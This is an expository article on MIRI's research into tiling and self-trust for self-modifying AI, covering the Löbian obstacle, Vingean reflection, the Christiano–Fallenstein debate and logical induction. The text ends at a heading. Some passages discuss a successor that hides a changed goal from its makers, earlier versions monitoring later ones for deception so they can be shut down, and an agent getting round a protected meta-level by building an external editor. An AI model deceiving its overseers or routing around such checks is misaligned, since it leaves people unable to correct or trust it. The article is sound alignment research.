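# Tiling and self-trust in MIRI's research agenda: from the Löbian obstacle to robust delegation

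## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust a successor like itself (2013)

An AI system that can write software may build a second agent to work on its behalf, or change its own code and carry on as a later version of itself. Researchers call either result a successor, and ask what grounds the original agent could have for believing that the successor will keep pursuing the same goal. The study of this question is called tiling, after identical tiles that repeat across a floor. A set of an agent's properties tiles if an agent that has them does not want to change them in its successors or later selves. Abram Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that this matters because a safeguard does little good if the system that carries it has a motive to remove it.

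The problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system gets better at making itself better. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated that prospect in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). MIRI moved from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013, according to a speaker in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). One early product of the technical work was a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", about when an agent will approve a successor built like itself.

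Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that, in the most straightforward version of the problem, a parent that acts only on mathematical proofs cannot trust a child that reasons exactly as it does. This is surprising because the parent is content to act on the same reasoning itself, so it seems to have no grounds to object.

MIRI studied agents that act on proofs even though nobody there expected real AI systems to prove theorems before every action. Its *New report* (2015) says so, and defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Yudkowsky also worried that errors would accumulate. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goal each time it rewrites itself, the chance that the goal survives a hundred rewrites is about 37%. A proof carries no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true.

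### Trusting a program without predicting it

IBM's programmers did not know what moves their chess computer Deep Blue would make against Garry Kasparov. If they could have worked out the moves themselves, they could have beaten him without the machine. But they did know how the program searched through possible continuations. According to *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, this knowledge gave them a well-founded but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win.

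The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, generalises the example. An agent cannot predict in detail the actions of an agent smarter than itself, so it must reason about them abstractly. In a formal model, the parent may prove statements of the form "any action the child takes will meet a certain condition", but it must not reach its verdict by working out which action the child will take.

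Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what move it would make in a given position, even though the code determined the move and someone with enough time and paper could have calculated it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty of this kind, which more thinking could remove without new observations.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. A proof is a finite series of lines, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by the rules, and a computer can check it. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true.

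Kurt Gödel found a way to encode sentences and proofs as numbers. A theory T about numbers can therefore express claims about its own proofs, such as "T proves A", abbreviated Prov(A). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory at least this strong can prove its own consistency if a computer can list its axioms.

Anyone who believes in a proof system T will accept, for every sentence A, the claim "if T proves A, then A is true", or Prov(A) → A. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that T itself proves this claim only for those A that it also proves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the result by saying that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer."

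To prove this, suppose T proves Prov(A) → A. Using Gödel's encoding, we can construct a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A".

1. Suppose, reasoning inside T, that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a finite proof is just a calculation.
2. T also proves what L amounts to, namely "if T proves L, then A". Putting the two together, T proves A. So T has established Prov(L) → Prov(A).
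3. By the starting assumption, Prov(A) → A. Hence T proves Prov(L) → A.
4. But Prov(L) → A is what L amounts to. So T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, T proves Prov(L).
6. Steps 3 and 5 together yield A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. If T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then T proves 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the quoted sentence means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

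Very little in the argument depends on arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) says that it requires a self-referential sentence like L, the ability to draw consequences inside Prov, the step from "provable" to "provably provable", and the rule that whatever T proves, T proves to be provable. If "provable" is replaced with "known", the standard logic of knowledge, called S5, meets these requirements once it admits self-referential sentences. Because S5 also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, the agent then knows every sentence, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief breaks down in a similar way. Ahrenbach argues against banning self-referential sentences, on the grounds that people reason about them perfectly well and any advanced artificial agent will too.

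### The Löbian obstacle

A parent agent with a goal G performs an action only if theory T proves that the action achieves G. It is considering whether to switch on a child that follows the same rule with the same theory.

The parent can read the child's code. From this it can prove that the child will act, and that whatever action b the child takes, T will have proved "b achieves G". (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also cover a child that does nothing, by counting an uneventful outcome as acceptable.) What the parent needs in order to switch the child on is a proof that G will in fact come about. So there is a gap, and only one kind of statement will fill it:

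*For every b: if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.*

If the parent knew which b the child would choose, it would not need this statement, because it could prove for itself that this b achieves G. But then the parent would have done all the child's thinking, which the Vingean principle rules out, so the parent has to accept the child's proofs without having seen them.

By Löb's theorem, if T proved the missing statement for each b, it would also prove that each b achieves G. Suppose G is that a certain building is still standing tomorrow, and b is demolishing it tonight. T would prove that the demolition leaves the building standing, and the rule meant to screen out bad actions would approve it. If T proved the same principle for all sentences, not just those about actions and goals, it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove the missing statement, and the parent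 refuses to build a copy of itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 forum post, gives a simpler version of the puzzle. A program is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it will accept a certain other program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in the chain to take the chocolate. The obvious design accepts a successor only on a proof that the successor is "good", meaning that every chain of successors starting from it takes the chocolate. To accept itself, the program would have to prove that any successor with a proof of goodness really is good. That includes a program that refuses chocolate, so by Löb's theorem T would prove that the chocolate-refuser is good, which is false.

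The difficulty arises even when an agent does not hand over control. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant only to prove theorems, in the same theory that the machine uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for, the machine still cannot act, because it has learned only that the sentence is provable, not that it is true. It must fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

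Weaver's easy remedy for the assistant is to change the rule and let the machine act on "A is provable" in any way it could act on A. This does not carry over to a child that acts for itself, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgement the child might make, not just one report about one sentence.

### Trust that runs out

An obvious way around this is to give the parent a stronger theory than the child. By Gödel's and Löb's theorems, a theory cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Let T+2 extend T+1 in the same way, and so on.

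A parent that uses T+3 can approve a child that uses T+2, since T+3 proves T+2 sound. The child can approve a grandchild that uses T+1, which can approve a great-grandchild that uses plain T. The great-grandchild cannot approve any agent that reasons in T or anything stronger, so self-improvement stops after three generations.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though the agent was meant to be improving itself. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and it is a theorem that every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 proves the general statement. If T is PA, the grandchild in the example could approve a plan that relied on the general statement, but the great-grandchild could not.

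Starting at a higher level only delays the end. A parent at level one million gets a million generations. Logicians also define infinite levels, the lowest of which, ω, is above all the finite ones. A parent at level ω must give its child a finite level, however large, and the levels decrease from there. Starting at a higher infinite level doesn't avoid the problem, because any descending sequence of these levels ends after finitely many steps.

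### Two ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two constructions in which the chain of successors never has to end and the agents' theories never fall below a fixed strength, but both give the agent beliefs that no one would want it to have.

One approach uses an infinite descending sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on. Each contains all of PA and has an axiom that the next is sound. An agent that uses T0 builds one that uses T1, which builds one that uses T2, and so on without end. In this plain form the approach fails, because raising every index in a T0 proof by one gives a T1 proof. T0 can prove that this always works, so it can prove that T1 proves every statement T0 does, provided the statement does not involve the indices. Since T0 also has the axiom that T1 is sound, it can conclude that T0 is sound for these statements too. By Löb's theorem, T0 is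 then inconsistent.

The repair is to make each axiom conditional, so that the axiom in Tn becomes "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then the next theory is sound." ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics and a much stronger theory than PA. A finite calculation confirms the condition for any particular n, so each theory still proves the next one sound. The trick of raising the indices, however, requires proving the condition for every n at once. That would amount to proving ZF consistent, which these theories cannot do.

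The drawback is that T0 proves something false. T0 can still prove that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would go through and T0 would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. An agent using T0 would be sure that a computer searching for contradictions in set theory will eventually find one, which almost no mathematician believes. An agent that acts on its proofs should not have false theorems about which computations will finish, since its goal might come to depend on one.

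The other construction is called parametric polymorphism. Every agent in the chain uses the same theory, which includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. One of its axioms says that if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. So when the child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that, if κ is greater than zero, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the parent's conclusion is about κ − 1 rather than κ, and the theory never proves that κ is greater than zero. The theory is consistent because its axioms are true for every value of κ. The new axiom is vacuously true at zero, and if the axioms are true at one value, they are true at the next.

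From outside the system, a designer can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, so a chain of any length will be safe. But the agent cannot prove that κ is greater than zero, and if κ is zero, "safe for κ steps" guarantees nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose the theory as a real agent's reasoning system, and it is hard to say what believing in κ would mean for an agent.

Weaver called the constructions clever but said "they have a nonstandard flavor", and thought this was probably unavoidable without changing the problem. Weaver's own solution has much the same flavour. It uses an endless series of unspecified numbers, each larger than the next, to set the standard of justification for each agent. Weaver also answered a question raised in the draft, which was whether a theory could be designed to prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable in this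 theory". Weaver showed that no consistent theory containing PA can do this. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that every A(n) is provable, because either n encodes no such proof, and a finite check confirms it, or n does, and the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory then proved "for every n, A(n)", it would be proving its own consistency.

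An agent that overcomes the obstacle faces another danger, the procrastination paradox, in which it trusts its later selves too readily and puts a task off forever. The later forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and a modified version of the descending sequence each avoid both problems. It adds that researchers were still dissatisfied with these models but had not spelled out why.

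*Working through a small tiling result* gives a more recent solution to the chocolate puzzle. It redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program no longer has to show that proofs of goodness are correct, only that one exists whenever it accepts a successor. This is true by construction, so the program accepts itself. The solution is brittle, as the post says, because the program still rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, which ought to be just as safe.

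The solution also depends on the puzzle treating eating chocolate and choosing a successor as separate questions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew that separating an agent's actions in the world from its changes to itself makes the obstacle easy to avoid, but they did not want to rely on that separation, because an agent is part of the world. An agent that faces special restrictions on editing its own code could build a device that edits the code from outside.

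### What the draft left open for probabilistic agents

Real agents usually have probabilities, rather than proofs, that their actions will succeed. The draft offers only a crude extension of its results to this case.

Part of the trouble is that a proof in T stays valid whatever axioms are added, while new information can change a probability. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average. It should accept a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, since the average is $30, but refuse if it learns that the coin has landed tails. This matters for trust because one might hope to build an agent from an unreliable part that suggests actions with proofs and a reliable part that checks them. The worst the unreliable part can then do is leave out a good suggestion, so that the agent does nothing. If the agent relied on probabilities instead, the unreliable part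 could get it to accept the bet by leaving out the fact that the coin landed tails.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff got their parent to trust a probabilistic child by requiring the child to observe every uncertain quantity before acting. This works, but it defeats most of the purpose of using probabilities. The formalism cannot assign a quantity a probability in advance, because assigning 0.7 to an event that is later observed would imply that 0.7 = 1.

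The draft also did not settle what rule a probabilistic agent should use to choose actions. An agent cannot find the best possible action except in trivial cases. If it instead accepts any plan that is good enough, it can make absurd choices. Suppose it needs an expected score of 2 × 10^15 and finds an action certain to yield 10^16. It could meet its target exactly by taking that action with probability 30%, doing nothing with probability 60%, and destroying 10^16 worth of value with probability 10%. Under a third rule, the agent switches plans whenever it finds a better one. An agent meant to save humanity from an asteroid might then start with "do nothing", switch to "save a thousand people and shut down", and never look for the plan that saves everyone.

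There was some reason to hope that probabilities might weaken the obstacle. In March 2013 *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced an approach by Paul Christiano, in which a theory assigns probabilities to sentences and can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though not exactly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* later suggested that Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments and can revise its conclusions. But assigning sensible probabilities to its own beliefs does not tell an agent when to build another agent, and in 2013 nobody had formally described an agent that used Christiano's approach to make decisions.

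## Self-trust in the 2014 technical agenda and the dispute over its importance (2014–2016)

In 2014 MIRI made tiling one part of a wider research programme, which its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they name three challenges in building one. Its designers must create an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, specify beneficial goals formally, and make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, because early versions will contain mistakes.

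Soares and Fallenstein derive six research topics from these challenges. Four fall under "highly reliable agent designs": how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason under logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection, which is reasoning reliably about a smarter agent while respecting the Vingean principle. The other two are designs that tolerate human error and ways of teaching a system what to value.

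A topic had to meet four conditions to get onto the list. It had to be tractable, with concrete problems on which people could make progress immediately. It had to be uncrowded, so Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they thought crucial but which many researchers already studied. It had to be focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely delegate to AI systems. People could safely delegate computer vision research, because almost any AI system would have reasons to improve its own vision. But they could not safely rely on an agent with reasons to deceive its programmers to design systems that accept correction.

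In the original version, Soares and Fallenstein discuss at some length whether people could delegate the work of finding a better theory of decision-making to a system that already makes good enough decisions, confined to areas where people trust those decisions. They answer that people do not know enough even for this indirect approach, and would first need to understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the system would do the job correctly.

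A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, shortens that discussion and softens some claims. The original states that theory must come first in safety-critical applications, while the revision limits this to "certain theoretical insights". The pages on Vingean reflection are almost unchanged, except that the revision corrects the original's reference to a system attaining "self-modification through superintelligence", which reversed the two terms.

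### From a first system to the Löbian obstacle

The argument for studying Vingean reflection has seven steps.

1. People may not specify a superintelligence directly. They seem more likely to build a generally intelligent system that goes on to create a superintelligence or turn itself into one.
2. The reliability of that superintelligence then depends on how well the first system reasoned when it made its successor.
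3. Reasoning about a system of human-level intelligence differs in kind from reasoning about a simple program. Engineers could use existing verification methods to ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be another matter, because a general has far more freedom and can invent strategies that nobody expected.
4. By the Vingean principle, the first system cannot just check what its successor would do in every situation. That rules out simple methods such as backward induction, which works back from the choices that later agents would make.
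5. The first system therefore needs a reliable way to reason about smarter agents in the abstract. Soares and Fallenstein call the search for one the Vingean Reflection problem.
6. With so much at stake, the first system might want extremely high confidence before it changes itself. When people want confidence of that kind, for example in autopilot software, they often use formal logic.
7. But an agent that relies on formal logic has trouble verifying another agent that reasons in a similar way. How it could gain very high confidence in such an agent, without running into paradoxes of self-reference, is the second stated problem, the Löbian Obstacle.

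The argument doesn't mention proofs until step 6, so someone could accept the Vingean Reflection problem and still think the Löbian obstacle is a distraction. Step 2 is also a stronger claim than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein write that the impact of a self-improving system "depends entirely" on the original agent's reasoning about its changes, which excludes the possibility that people, or an older version of the system, could catch a mistake afterwards.

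Soares and Fallenstein also concede in a footnote that an agent reasoning perfectly under logical uncertainty would reason well about its successors without any special theory. They want to study reasoning about successors separately as a precaution, because human designers are fallible and a mistake here would matter most.

They give several reasons for starting with formal logic even though real systems will have to reason under uncertainty. A real system might use probabilities for most purposes and something close to formal verification for critical decisions. Idealised models also supply concepts that practical work needs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of an ideal player, which searches the tree of all possible continuations, showed how a machine could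 choose moves in principle. No computer can search the full tree, but without the concept of that search it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program should work.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that the difficulty extends beyond formal proofs. They report that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over "in a straightforward way" to early probabilistic logics. They cite Fallenstein's 2014 working paper "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic", whose title recalls the paradox of the agent that puts a task off forever, for results that apply under logical uncertainty. This is good evidence that adding probabilities doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. It is weaker evidence about uncertain reasoning in general, because a better probabilistic theory might not have the defects of the early ones. Later work on tiling was more hopeful on this point.

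### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, whose probabilistic logic had raised hopes in 2013, doubted that the problem deserved high priority. His essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, hosted on Arbital, appeared by 21 November 2014, when Fallenstein replied to it.

Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. When A considers building another agent, B, it can estimate how well things would go if B existed, as it would estimate any other quantity. Because A's estimates are as good as ours, it will not predictably rate B too high or too low. If B has the same goals, A will see that B's existence tends to be good, without needing a special theory of trust.

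Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve Vingean reflection on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to a human-level AI. If he is right, the problem fails two of the agenda's own tests, because it is not specific to alignment and is safe to delegate.

One could reply that a long series of self-modifications requires extraordinary confidence in each, but Christiano thinks the series would be short. Once AI systems do most of the design of AI, a few changes would make the original system obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency by more than 13, so he concludes that people should be thinking about tens of changes, not billions. A shorter series also gives errors less chance to accumulate. With Yudkowsky's illustrative 1% chance of corruption at each rewrite, the goal has about a 90% chance of surviving ten rewrites,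 against 37% for a hundred.

A system might make thousands of small changes rather than ten large ones, but its designers could save them up and release them together. Even just before a release that brings a 30% speedup, the system would run at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had, so it loses less than a quarter of its potential speed by waiting. Combining many changes would not necessarily make a release hopelessly risky. Ordinary software also has many parts, and their failures tend to be correlated.

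Christiano also thinks that the most worrying errors are unusual. An error that breaks the successor will be noticed. A dangerous error leaves the successor behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly changes its goal, which gives it a motive to hide the change. He also argues that earlier versions can watch later ones, that several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail at once, and that AI design generally has no adversary like the attackers who search for the rare conditions under which ordinary software fails. The last point is less secure, because a successor with the wrong goal could itself become the adversary. Christiano mentions this possibility but does not think such a successor is similar to a software attacker in the relevant way.

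Another worry is that mistakes about what counts as valid reasoning might become permanent. If the designers leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the first AI system will treat it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that a system with the goal of making accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning help it do so. People also have no axiom that their own beliefs are true, and trust themselves to the extent that experience has shown them to be trustworthy.

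On this view, an agent should treat its own judgement like the opinion of a wise colleague, as evidence, which new considerations can outweigh. Christiano discusses the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." He says that an agent that learns it assigns the sentence 49% probability should change its mind and believe it. If the sentence refers to the agent's current beliefs, this change makes it false, so the example shows how an agent can revise an opinion but not what probability it should settle on. Christiano acknowledges that nobody yet knew how an agent should learn that a source is trustworthy, but he thinks it is a mistake to look for the answer in methods for "licensing" successors.

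### What Fallenstein conceded

The objection changed much of Fallenstein's thinking. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Fallenstein takes seriously a plan to build a first agent as good as humans at mathematical philosophy, the kind of work that produces new methods of reasoning. The agent would improve itself a few tens of times, and the resulting agent would then invent a decision-making method reliable enough for an intelligence explosion, a much longer and more radical series of self-improvements.

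Fallenstein accepts Christiano's arithmetic for the first stage and adds that twenty improvements of 30% would give a factor of about 190. Each version would stay in place to watch the next. If it noticed the newer version reasoning badly or thinking about how to deceive it, someone could shut the newer version down and fix the fault. The older version would only need to detect harmful errors, not prevent every error.

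Fallenstein adds a condition that Christiano had not stated, which is that the first agent must have a clean design that its human makers understand. Otherwise, nobody could be confident that the monitors were looking in the right places. Fallenstein still does not think such monitoring would be reliable enough for a whole intelligence explosion.

The remaining disagreement is about whether people could get a suitable first agent in time. They would need good reason to believe, as Christiano's thought experiment assumes, that it was really pursuing the goals they gave it and would keep reasoning well about problems unlike any they had tested.

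According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mostly about an agent's goals. He initially thought that if an agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, its reasoning could probably be trusted to carry its goals through an intelligence explosion, whether or not those goals were good. Fallenstein was more worried about the reasoning, because proving theorems does not test how an agent copes when a new theory of the world overturns the concepts in which its goals are stated, or when it stops treating itself as separate from its surroundings. An agent might also have some bad philosophical idea so rarely that no test would reveal it. Yudkowsky apparently shifted considerably on hearing the first two examples. Christiano did not, and replied in the comments that handling both is part of making good predictions about the world.

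Fallenstein argues that a clever person may withstand strange situations that could defeat a well-tested machine, because natural selection is much better than human engineers at making robust things. Trees survive holes in their trunks, and animals adapt to life in cities. Natural selection may have given human reasoning the same robustness, in which case an artificial system could match people on every test and still lack it.

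This is why proofs mattered to Fallenstein, who expected an AI system to use something like them on a "critical path", for steps where an error would be catastrophic. A system writing database software, for instance, could choose its algorithms by judgement and then prove that the finished program met its specification. Proofs would give designers grounds to trust the system in cases they had not tested, and to believe it when it reported high confidence. But Fallenstein admitted that proofs don't offer similar assurance about mathematical philosophy, the work the plan would give the first agent. Fallenstein had not firmly decided what to work on next, but thought a wider range of approaches would probably get more time, and expected to keep studying the use of something like proofs for certain tasks.

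### A protected meta-level

Another reason Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to matter early was that AI systems might help improve their own code well before they reached human level, much as programmers already used compilers to produce machine code. In the comments, Fallenstein doubted that this justified work on the Löbian obstacle, because a protected meta-level would be simpler and probably enough. A protected meta-level is a fixed part of the system that approves changes to the rest and that only people can modify.

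The Milawa theorem prover shows how this works. It starts with a small verifier, a program that checks proofs. To replace it with a verifier that accepts a more powerful proof language, a user must supply a proof that the new verifier will accept only theorems the old one could also have accepted. Once the old verifier has checked this proof, Milawa makes the switch. The user can later replace the second verifier with a third in the same way.

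The Löbian obstacle does not block this chain of verifiers, because the code that switches from one to the next is not itself replaced. The first verifier has to check only which theorems the second will accept, not whether the second will choose a good replacement for itself, because the second never makes that choice. If each verifier also replaced the switching code, the first would have to establish that any replacement the second approved was safe. It would then need the principle that whatever is proved safe is safe, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

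Fallenstein thinks this arrangement would cause serious problems for an AI system that acts in the world. It assumes a firm boundary between the system and everything else, and it ties the system to one architecture. An agent that cannot edit its own meta-level could still build a second machine without one. But the concession narrows the case for tiling research. If AI systems only help programmers with limited tasks, a fixed meta-level may well be enough, and the obstacle matters mainly for agents that are free to build whatever they like.

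### Proof checkers and a logic inside itself

On 15 January 2015 MIRI released Fallenstein and Soares's "Vingean Reflection", one of six reports that explained the agenda. It adds the criticism that expected-utility maximisation, the standard model of rational choice, does not respect the Vingean principle. In this model, an agent picks the action with the best average outcome. The model also assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so an agent that had read its successor's code would already know all the successor's actions.

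As an alternative, the report develops the suggester–verifier design, which splits an agent into an unreliable part that proposes actions with proofs and a reliable part that checks them, as in the 2013 discussion of probabilities. The suggester can be powerful and hard to understand, because people have to trust only the much simpler verifier. If a proof fails, the agent takes a default action. But one possible action is to replace the whole agent, including the verifier, and if the replacement relies on the same kind of proofs, the Löbian obstacle returns. Fallenstein had already said that agents of this type that switch only to plans they can show to be better are "not a solution to the real problem".

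Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, worked with Fallenstein on building such systems in software. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar describes the aim as a system that always satisfies some safety property but can otherwise improve itself in any way. A system with too little self-trust cannot make even simple changes to itself, while one with too much reasons unsoundly about its successors.

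Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, took a step towards this in higher-order logic (HOL), which a family of proof-checking programs uses. They wanted to derive a statement from the fact that HOL proves it, and to have a computer check the derivation. This required two copies of the logic. They worked in outer HOL, and inside it they wrote a description of HOL, called inner HOL, in which formulas are data.

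Suppose inner HOL proves the formula that stands for a statement A. Kumar and collaborators had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model whose objects mirror those of outer HOL. The inner expression for "the number after x", for instance, must refer to the counterpart of the actual number after x. Their software automatically proves that a given expression's inner and outer meanings match. The formula for A is true in this model and its meaning matches that of A, so A is true.

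By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove itself consistent, so outer HOL still needs an extra assumption to construct the model. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that this assumption is simpler than the one in Kumar's earlier work, which assumed a whole model of set theory.

Inner HOL cannot reuse the assumption to justify another copy of itself, so Fallenstein and Kumar face the same loss of strength as a parent agent that must give its child a weaker theory. Their remedy, model polymorphism, assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals so that the reasoning can be repeated. It is meant for systems that replace every part of themselves, including the mechanism that makes the replacement, which Milawa keeps fixed.

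The work made one kind of reflective reasoning precise enough for a computer to check, but it added assumptions to do so and did not supply a safety property worth proving. In *Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, Kumar (2017) called proofs about AI systems premature because it was still unclear what the systems should be required to do. Kumar considered reflective reasoning the one area where formal methods could already help.

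## How "Embedded Agency" made tiling one case of robust delegation (2015–2018)

While Fallenstein and Kumar were getting computers to check reflective proofs, other MIRI researchers looked for ways for an agent to assign probabilities to the behaviour of agents like itself.

### Agents that can foresee each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the players are computer programs with unlimited time, and each can read the other's code. If each tries to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, neither finishes, because every simulation contains another one.

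*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) got around this with a hypothetical device. An oracle is a black box that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle takes a program and a probability p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

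This randomness prevents paradoxes. Imagine a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule then allows either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle obeys the rule for every program at once. They also showed that agents who use such an oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

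*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gave the same device, a reflective oracle, to an idealised predictor that weighs every program that could have produced the data it has seen. With the oracle, the predictor can learn to predict a world that contains predictors as powerful as itself. The paper also notes that the real world has no reflective oracles, so real systems will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), some reflective oracles are at least "limit computable", which means that a program can produce ever closer approximations of their answers but cannot calculate how close they are.

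A further difficulty for tiling is that an agent can determine the probability of anything its successor might do by asking about different values of p. It can therefore foresee the results of the successor's judgement and doesn't have to trust that judgement in the abstract. The Vingean principle rules out such foresight when the successor is smarter than the agent.

### Trust in later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) provided a more useful model for tiling, based on a reasoner with limited time. The reasoner is a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences. Each probability acts as a price. At a probability of 30%, traders can pay 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The inductor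 must set its prices so that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

Because of this requirement, if a quick method generates a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give them probabilities near 1, often long before the prover reaches them. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for the proofs. If PA is consistent, an inductor that reasons in PA also learns to expect no contradiction from PA in proofs up to any computable length, although it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. It can learn the same kind of trust in set theory, which is stronger than PA. An agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot gain that trust.

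The inductor can also reason about itself. Christiano had discussed the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability" without settling what probability an agent should give it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for a series of such sentences, one per day, the inductor's probability converges to 50%. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents and sell if it were clearly above. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that they can't tell which side it will fall on.

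What should the inductor think of its own later beliefs? Let P(A) be the probability it gives to sentence A today, and P′(A) the probability it will give on some later day. One might ask for this:

P(A | P′(A) > p) ≥ p

In words, if the inductor learned that it would later give A a probability above p, it would give A a probability of at least p now. This is like the principle Prov(A) → A, with high confidence in place of proof. But this condition is too strong. Let L be the sentence "P′(L) < 0.8". An inductor that learns that P′(L) is above 0.8 should conclude that L is false, so its probability for L should be near 0 rather than at least 0.8.

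The self-trust theorem avoids the problem by blurring what today's inductor knows about the later belief:

E[1(A) × Ind(P′(A) > p)] ≳ p × E[Ind(P′(A) > p)]

Here E is the inductor's expected value today, and 1(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if false. Ind is 0 if P′(A) is no higher than p, 1 if P′(A) exceeds p by at least a small margin, and rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass.

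Suppose the inductor assigns a 50% probability to later being well over 90% confident in A, and a 50% probability to being less than 90% confident. The right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The inductor must therefore assign a probability of at least about 45% to being that confident and also being right, which means it expects to be right at least 90% of the time when it is that confident. The sentence L no longer causes trouble, because P′(L) will be so close to 0.8 that both sides are nearly zero.

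The theorem also rules out a reasoner that gives A a probability of 50% today and expects to give it 0% later if A is true and 100% if A is false. Its expected later probability is still 50%, yet it would be foolish to rely on its later self.

MIRI had planned to give Vingean reflection less attention in 2016, after years without a major advance. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that logical induction then proved "surprisingly useful" for several open tiling problems.

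### Why good beliefs are not enough

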